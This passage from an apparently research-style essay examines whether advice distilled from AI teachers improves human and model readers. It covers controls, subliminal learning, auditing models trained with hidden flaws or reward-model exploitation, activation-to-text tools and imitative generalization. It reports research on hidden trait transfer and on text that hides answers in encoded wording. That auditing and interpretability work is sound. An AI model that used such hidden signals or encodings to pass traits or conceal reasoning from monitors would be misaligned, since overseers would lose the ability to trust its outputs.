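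Training raised the student's average score without the adviser from 45.3 to 59.8, compared with the adviser's score of 80.7. When the researchers repeated the training with the adviser's replies deleted from the transcripts, the student scored 56.9. When they replaced the replies with ones about another task, it scored 54.6. If the version with deleted replies is the control, including the replies closed 12 per cent of the gap between the control's score and the adviser's. That figure leaves out the effect of advice that had already shaped the student's actions, because those actions stayed in the transcripts.

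One version of the student could ask for help during training but did not learn from the transcripts. It scored 62.4 with the adviser present and 47.5 without. The fully trained student scored 61.4 with the adviser and 59.8 without. A test with the adviser present would have wrongly ranked the first student as better at working independently. The flowchart studies had the same problem with people who could still see the instructions.

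The adviser's skill is in its weights, and its replies cover only what the student asked about. The replies also address particular tasks, so they are not general advice.

### Skill that passes without an explanation

In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) removed the explanations. A reasoning model normally writes its thoughts in a marked block before each action. The researchers recorded stronger models working in AppWorld, left this block empty, and deleted any remarks around the action. They trained small student models on the remaining commands, mixed with some of the students' own earlier writing on other subjects to keep the students from changing too much. At test time, the students could reason as usual.

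The table gives the percentage of AppWorld tasks that the student Qwen3-4B completed with each of two teachers:

| Training data | Qwen3.6-27B as teacher | GPT-5.6 Luna as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Actions only | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Actions and full reasoning | 29.2 | Reasoning hidden |
| Actions and short summaries of the reasoning | 34.5 | 48.2 |
| The teacher itself | 60.7 | 89.3 |

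When trained on the teacher's actions alone, the student closed 20 per cent of the gap to Qwen3.6-27B and 34 per cent of the gap to Luna. These actions were commands in program code, without the teacher's reasons for them. The student learned to act more like the teacher but kept its own wording when it reasoned. It still opened its reasoning with "Okay", as it had before training, whereas a student trained on the full reasoning usually switched to the teacher's "The user wants".

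Skill can therefore pass from one model to another without anyone putting it into words. The researchers did not need to know why Luna chose its commands, and they could not have found out by reading the training data. Professional Go players may have learned from KataGo's moves in much the same way.

Words still helped the student, and the summaries helped more than the full reasoning did. But the student wrote no summaries when tested, so by then their effect was in its weights. Kopiczko and colleagues also tried explanations written afterwards by a model that saw the task, the latest result and the action, but not the teacher's reasoning. The student trained on these completed 29.0 per cent of the tasks, gaining about two thirds as much as it did from the genuine summaries. The explanations were plausible guesses at the teacher's reasons, and the student improved even though nobody had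 checked whether they were right.

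## What a reader's improvement proves

The table compares the main cases. "Behaviour" means the advice came from the teacher's choices, and "internals" means it drew on what the teacher had stored or computed internally. The last column gives the recovered share where it can be calculated.

| Teacher | Source of the advice | Form | Readers | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablebase, two bishops against knight | Behaviour | Best moves on request | One specialist | None | Partial mastery; no share |
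| Tablebase, bishop and knight | Behaviour and a chess expert | Ten written goals | A program only | None | No learners tested |
| Metagol, grandparent rule | Internals (its rules) | Logical rules | 42 students | Examples | Share of 49% |
| MIPlain, Island Game | Internals (its rules) | Words and diagrams | 58 people | Practice alone | Helped with two-move wins, harmed three-move wins |
| Racing network | Behaviour | Program | A computer | Program found without the network | Share of 90% by lap time |
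| Search-and-rescue agents | Behaviour, through a decision tree | Words | 29 people | No explanation | Better predictions; nobody played |
| Kitchen network | Behaviour and learned values | One tip | 2,328 people in all groups | Other players' tip | Shares of 26% and 13% |
| Computed planning policy | Behaviour | Flowchart | 422 people in all groups | No advice | Shares of 53% and 41%; no significant gain in a third game |
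| AlphaZero | Internals and search | Examples | Four grandmasters | None | 29% if their earlier scores are the control |
| Program trained to beat KataGo | Behaviour | Plan the reader worked out | One Go expert | None | About 96% if the expert would otherwise never win |
| Maze agent | Behaviour | One sentence | 50 students | Map of another maze, or no help | Fewer steps; no exact scores |
| Agent that guesses a game's rules | Internals (its best guess) | Words | 120 people in all groups | Human players' messages | No significant advantage over human advice |
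| DeepSeek model practising mathematics | Behaviour | Written lessons | The same model | Lessons written without practice | 73.3 against 67.3 on AIME 2025; no separate teacher, so no share |
| Qwen3-8B | Behaviour | Evolved prompts | GPT-4.1 Mini | Original prompts | 9.0 points gained; the teacher's lead is too small for a share |

Among the human readers, the highest share comes from a case with no comparison group, and the lowest from one that compared the advice with another tip of similar length. The tasks differ too much to prove that weak comparisons inflated the shares, but this pattern is a reason not to rank the methods by share.

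If readers do better with the advice than with good control advice, the advice contains something helpful that the control lacks. This helpful part may still have come from someone other than the teacher, or describe the teacher wrongly.

### How an improvement can mislead

A reader may improve because of knowledge the writer supplied, as o3 apparently did when it turned lists of chess concepts into prose for a weaker model. An expert's contribution, such as the barrier in the bishop-and-knight advice, is harder to measure.

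Sometimes almost any hint would help, which the mortgage experiment could not rule out because its control group read nothing.

Advice can also make readers try harder or look for a different kind of answer. The grandmasters' share of 29 per cent compares the 24 of 51 puzzles they solved after seeing AlphaZero's lines with the 13 of 52 they solved before. If a control group had studied lines from random positions and solved 40 per cent of the puzzles just by learning to consider stranger moves, the share measured against that group would be 12 per cent. Without such a group, we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

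Advice can be useful without describing what the teacher does. Examples are the maze rule "On red, go south" and the made-up reasons that helped a student model in the experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues.

A machine reader may also respond to patterns that people cannot see. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues took a language model that preferred owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, describes the same effect with a teacher that behaved in broadly misaligned ways. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

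Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a direction in the student's activations, and removing that direction eliminates nearly all of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank fine-tuning, which restricts how the weights can change. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), another group also found the effect only with low-rank training but took this as a clue to how the effect works. In chains where each student taught the next, the trait faded slowly if it reached the first student at all.

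*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so looking only for the teacher's trait can miss the effect.

All these students learned by changing their weights, so the experiments do not show that a model can pick up a hidden trait by reading a page of advice. The risk is greatest when a student trains on text from a copy of itself. Two precautions are to use a reader with a different base model and to have a third model paraphrase the page first. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that paraphrasing the data or shuffling the numbers destroyed the signal in earlier studies. If a paraphrased page still helps, the benefit probably comes from its meaning.

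### How a failure can mislead

A reader may be unable to use a correct explanation. A student given the bishop-and-knight goals might not be able to search far enough ahead to reach them, and a player of the Island Game might not have the memory that the three-move strategy requires. Having a computer follow the text exactly, as with the planning flowcharts, shows whether the strategy itself is good.

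Bastani and colleagues warn that a reader can also follow a correct tip and still not improve, if they handle later decisions badly. Schut and colleagues say overthinking may have affected the grandmasters' scores.

Some skills may not fit into a short text. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, the simpler policies almost always matched the original networks on basic control tasks, but on average they fell well short on simulated robots and Atari games. The networks' skill may still have a short description, because the right vocabulary can make a policy much shorter, as it did for the paddle in Pong. Schut and colleagues see a similar problem in describing new chess concepts. Existing words are tied to familiar ideas, so any description will resemble those ideas, and a truly new concept may need a new word.

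### What other tests catch

A prediction test catches advice that is useful but describes the teacher wrongly, such as "Keep your right hand on the wall" in the invented maze game.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, built a prediction test that closely resembles the advice test. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models also learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to cite a false rule, and some learned no explanation. GPT-5.1 received ten of a model's decisions and wrote a guess at the model's rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that guess to 90 new cases.

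In some conditions GPT-5.1 also received the model's own explanations or the output of a tool that examines the network. The table shows the percentage of new decisions that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly:

| What GPT-5.1 saw besides the ten decisions | Models with no explanation | Models that explain correctly | Models that cite a false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
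| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching estimates how much each fact influenced a decision, while circuit tracing tries to map the steps inside the network that led to it. The first row is the control that most of the human experiments lacked, in which the same writer saw only the same behaviour. The teacher's score is 100 per cent, since its own decisions count as correct. With models that gave no explanation, relevance patching therefore recovered 19 per cent of the teacher's lead. Correct explanations recovered 33 per cent, and false ones about −8 per cent.

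Zhong and colleagues also derive a limit on what a tool can add. Let *D* be the recorded decisions, *V* the model's own explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. For a predictor that makes the best possible use of what it has, adding *W* raises accuracy by at most

√(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where *I* is the information that *W* gives about *Y* beyond what the other three already give. If the model's behaviour and explanations already reveal the rule, even a perfect view of the network adds nothing. A tool can therefore look useful only because the researchers forgot to ask the model.

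A score based only on the reader's predictions would have missed most of GPT-5.1's progress. For the rules that used four facts, relevance patching raised its score for naming the right facts by 23 points out of 100, but prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2 to 60.8 per cent. GPT-5.1 often identified the right facts but not the exact thresholds.

Researchers can also test an explanation by editing the part of the network it refers to and checking whether the behaviour changes as the explanation implies. Schut and colleagues did this with familiar chess themes in AlphaZero. Editing can reveal that an explanation is based on information the network contains but does not use. A reader might still find such an explanation helpful. However, a successful edit does not show that a person could use the idea.

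In the third kind of test, researchers train a model to have a secret flaw and see whether investigators can find it. This test catches omissions that would not lower a score on the advice test. Go advice can be excellent without mentioning that KataGo misjudges rings of stones, but anyone relying on KataGo would want to know that. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The best tools overall questioned the model in a structured way, though tools that examine a model's internals helped with some models. The AI investigators often failed to use evidence the tools found, so a tool can fail this test even when it finds useful evidence.

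### Text from inside the network

None of the experiments with people compared advice based on a network's internals with advice from a similar writer who had only watched the network play. The closest evidence comes from tools that turn a language model's activations into text.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the best oracles matched or beat every alternative, including methods that did not look inside the model, on three of four auditing tasks. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that existing oracles often give vague answers and make things up. Oracles can also do well by working out from the activations what text the model was reading, then answering from that text.

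In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility on questions such as which currency a country uses. A model trained to read activations from Llama 3 was right 64 per cent of the time on average, the same as Llama 3 when given just the original text and the question. The researchers then taught an activation-reading model facts about invented people and gave it activations from a model that had never learned those facts. It still named a person's favourite food correctly 45 per cent of the time, so it was answering from its own knowledge.

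A natural-language autoencoder does not need a question. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained both models to reduce the error

‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

where *h* is the original activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the rebuilt activation. Their autoencoders captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

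Some of the descriptions passed an editing test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the words about rabbits to words about mice, rebuilt the activation from each version, and shifted the model's activations in the direction of the difference between the two. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match the edit.

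The autoencoders also helped to find a planted flaw in a model that had secretly learned to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. AI investigators with an autoencoder could discover this without seeing the training data, and did better than investigators without one. But they did not find significantly more of the resulting odd habits.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested such tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then judged whether the change would alter the behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Neither an activation oracle nor a natural-language autoencoder improved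 Claude's predictions over reading the conversation alone. Nor did a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into separate features.

The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever identified one as the cause of the other. The natural-language autoencoder did so for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues think planted flaws are easier to find because they show up as ideas with no source in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, among many other things.

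They also re-examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an autoencoder to explain strange behaviour, such as answering an English message in Russian. Opus could guess each explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. So far, the evidence shows that activation-to-text tools can beat watching behaviour when researchers have planted something unusual in a model, but they have not done so for ordinary behaviour. The test by Karvonen and colleagues covered only causes that can be checked by editing the prompt. The tools may be more useful for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested.

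### Training text to help its reader

The advice test scores a text after someone has written it. Paul Christiano proposed using a similar score to produce the text, and Beth Barnes explained the idea in 2021 under the name imitative generalization. Suppose that people have correct answers *y* for some cases *x* and want reliable answers for harder cases. They search for the text *z* that maximises

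log *P*<sub>*H*</sub>(*z*) + Σ log *P*<sub>*H*</sub>(*y* | *x*, *z*).

The first term measures how plausible a person finds the text. The second adds up the probability the person gives to the correct answer in each known case after reading the text. The person then uses the best-scoring text to answer the new cases.

For example, suppose that every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing in snow. The rule "dogs in snow are huskies" might fit the photographs as well as a description of a husky's face. A person would find the snow rule implausible and choose the description of the face, which also works when there is no snow. An ordinary network might learn the snow rule without anyone knowing.

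A strong optimiser might find texts that score well for bad reasons. A persuasive text could raise the first term by making a false theory sound plausible, and the known cases would not expose the error if the theory failed only on new ones. An encoded text could raise the second term by hiding the answers in its wording. A person might not notice the code, but people are too slow to score millions of texts, so a model would have to imitate their judgements, and it might respond to patterns that no person would see.

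Natural-language autoencoders are a partial test of this worry, because they are trained to write text that is useful to a machine reader. In early experiments, some that had not first been trained to write summaries drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. After adding that training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made little difference to the reconstructions.

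The descriptions were readable but often made false claims about what the model had been reading. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which a stand-in for the second model had to match each description to one of 40 activations. It succeeded 95.0 per cent of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9 per cent of the time after the researchers made one claim in each description false. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a flaw in the goal itself, because a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while wrongly explaining what the activation does.

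More training can make the problem worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that it made explanations of a model's activations more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. They slowed this increase by rewarding explanations that distinguish between whole ranges of possible activations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that scores on all their tests improved early in training, but scores on some auditing tasks could fall if training continued. Anyone who uses training to make text more helpful to human readers would therefore need to check separately whether the text is true.

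### A stronger experiment

This design combines the controls that earlier experiments used separately. The teacher would be a network trained to play a board game with newly invented rules, so neither people nor language models would already know good advice for it. The network would choose moves without search, because a page of advice cannot convey search. Researchers would also give it one harmless habit, such as preferring the left side of the board when two moves are equally good.

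1. **Set the test first.** Before anyone writes advice, the researchers lock away the test positions. Half come from the teacher's games. In the other half, cues that usually go together point to different moves.
2. **Use three kinds of author.** One kind sees the teacher's games and can ask for its move in any position. Another can also examine the network. The third knows only the rules of the game and writes the control advice. Several authors of each kind work independently for the same length of time.
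3. **Limit the text.** Each page has at most 400 words and may not list moves for particular positions.
4. **Use several kinds of reader.** These are beginners, strong players of other board games, and language models from two companies. The language models read the pages after another model has paraphrased them. A further group of each kind studies the teacher's games instead of a page, as Michie's criterion requires.
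5. **Assign pages at random.** Readers do not know what kind of author wrote theirs. They play half the test with the page in view and half without it.

A test would need about 385 independent games per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 50 to 60 per cent. Games by the same reader are not independent, and neither are results from readers of the same page, so the real experiment would need more games.

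Suppose that readers win 40 per cent of their games with control advice, 52 per cent with advice from authors who only watched, and 55 per cent with advice from authors who also looked inside the network. If the teacher wins 90 per cent, the two kinds of advice close 24 and 30 per cent of the gap between the control readers and the teacher. Looking inside added only 3 of the 15 points gained, which a comparison with control advice alone would not show. If the group that studied the games won 57 per cent, neither kind of advice would meet Michie's criterion.

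To check faithfulness, the researchers would split each page into claims. For each claim, they would build pairs of positions that differ only in the feature it mentions, and see whether the teacher's move changes as the claim implies. Where an author had linked a claim to part of the network, they would edit that part as well. They would also count how many authors noticed the harmless habit, perhaps from a separate report, since the habit would be useless as advice.

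Finally, they would find out which claims produced the improvement by replacing one claim at a time with filler and testing the pages on new readers. If those claims also pass the faithfulness checks, the readers improved because the author had understood something about the teacher. If the claims fail the checks, the author found good advice but explained the teacher wrongly.
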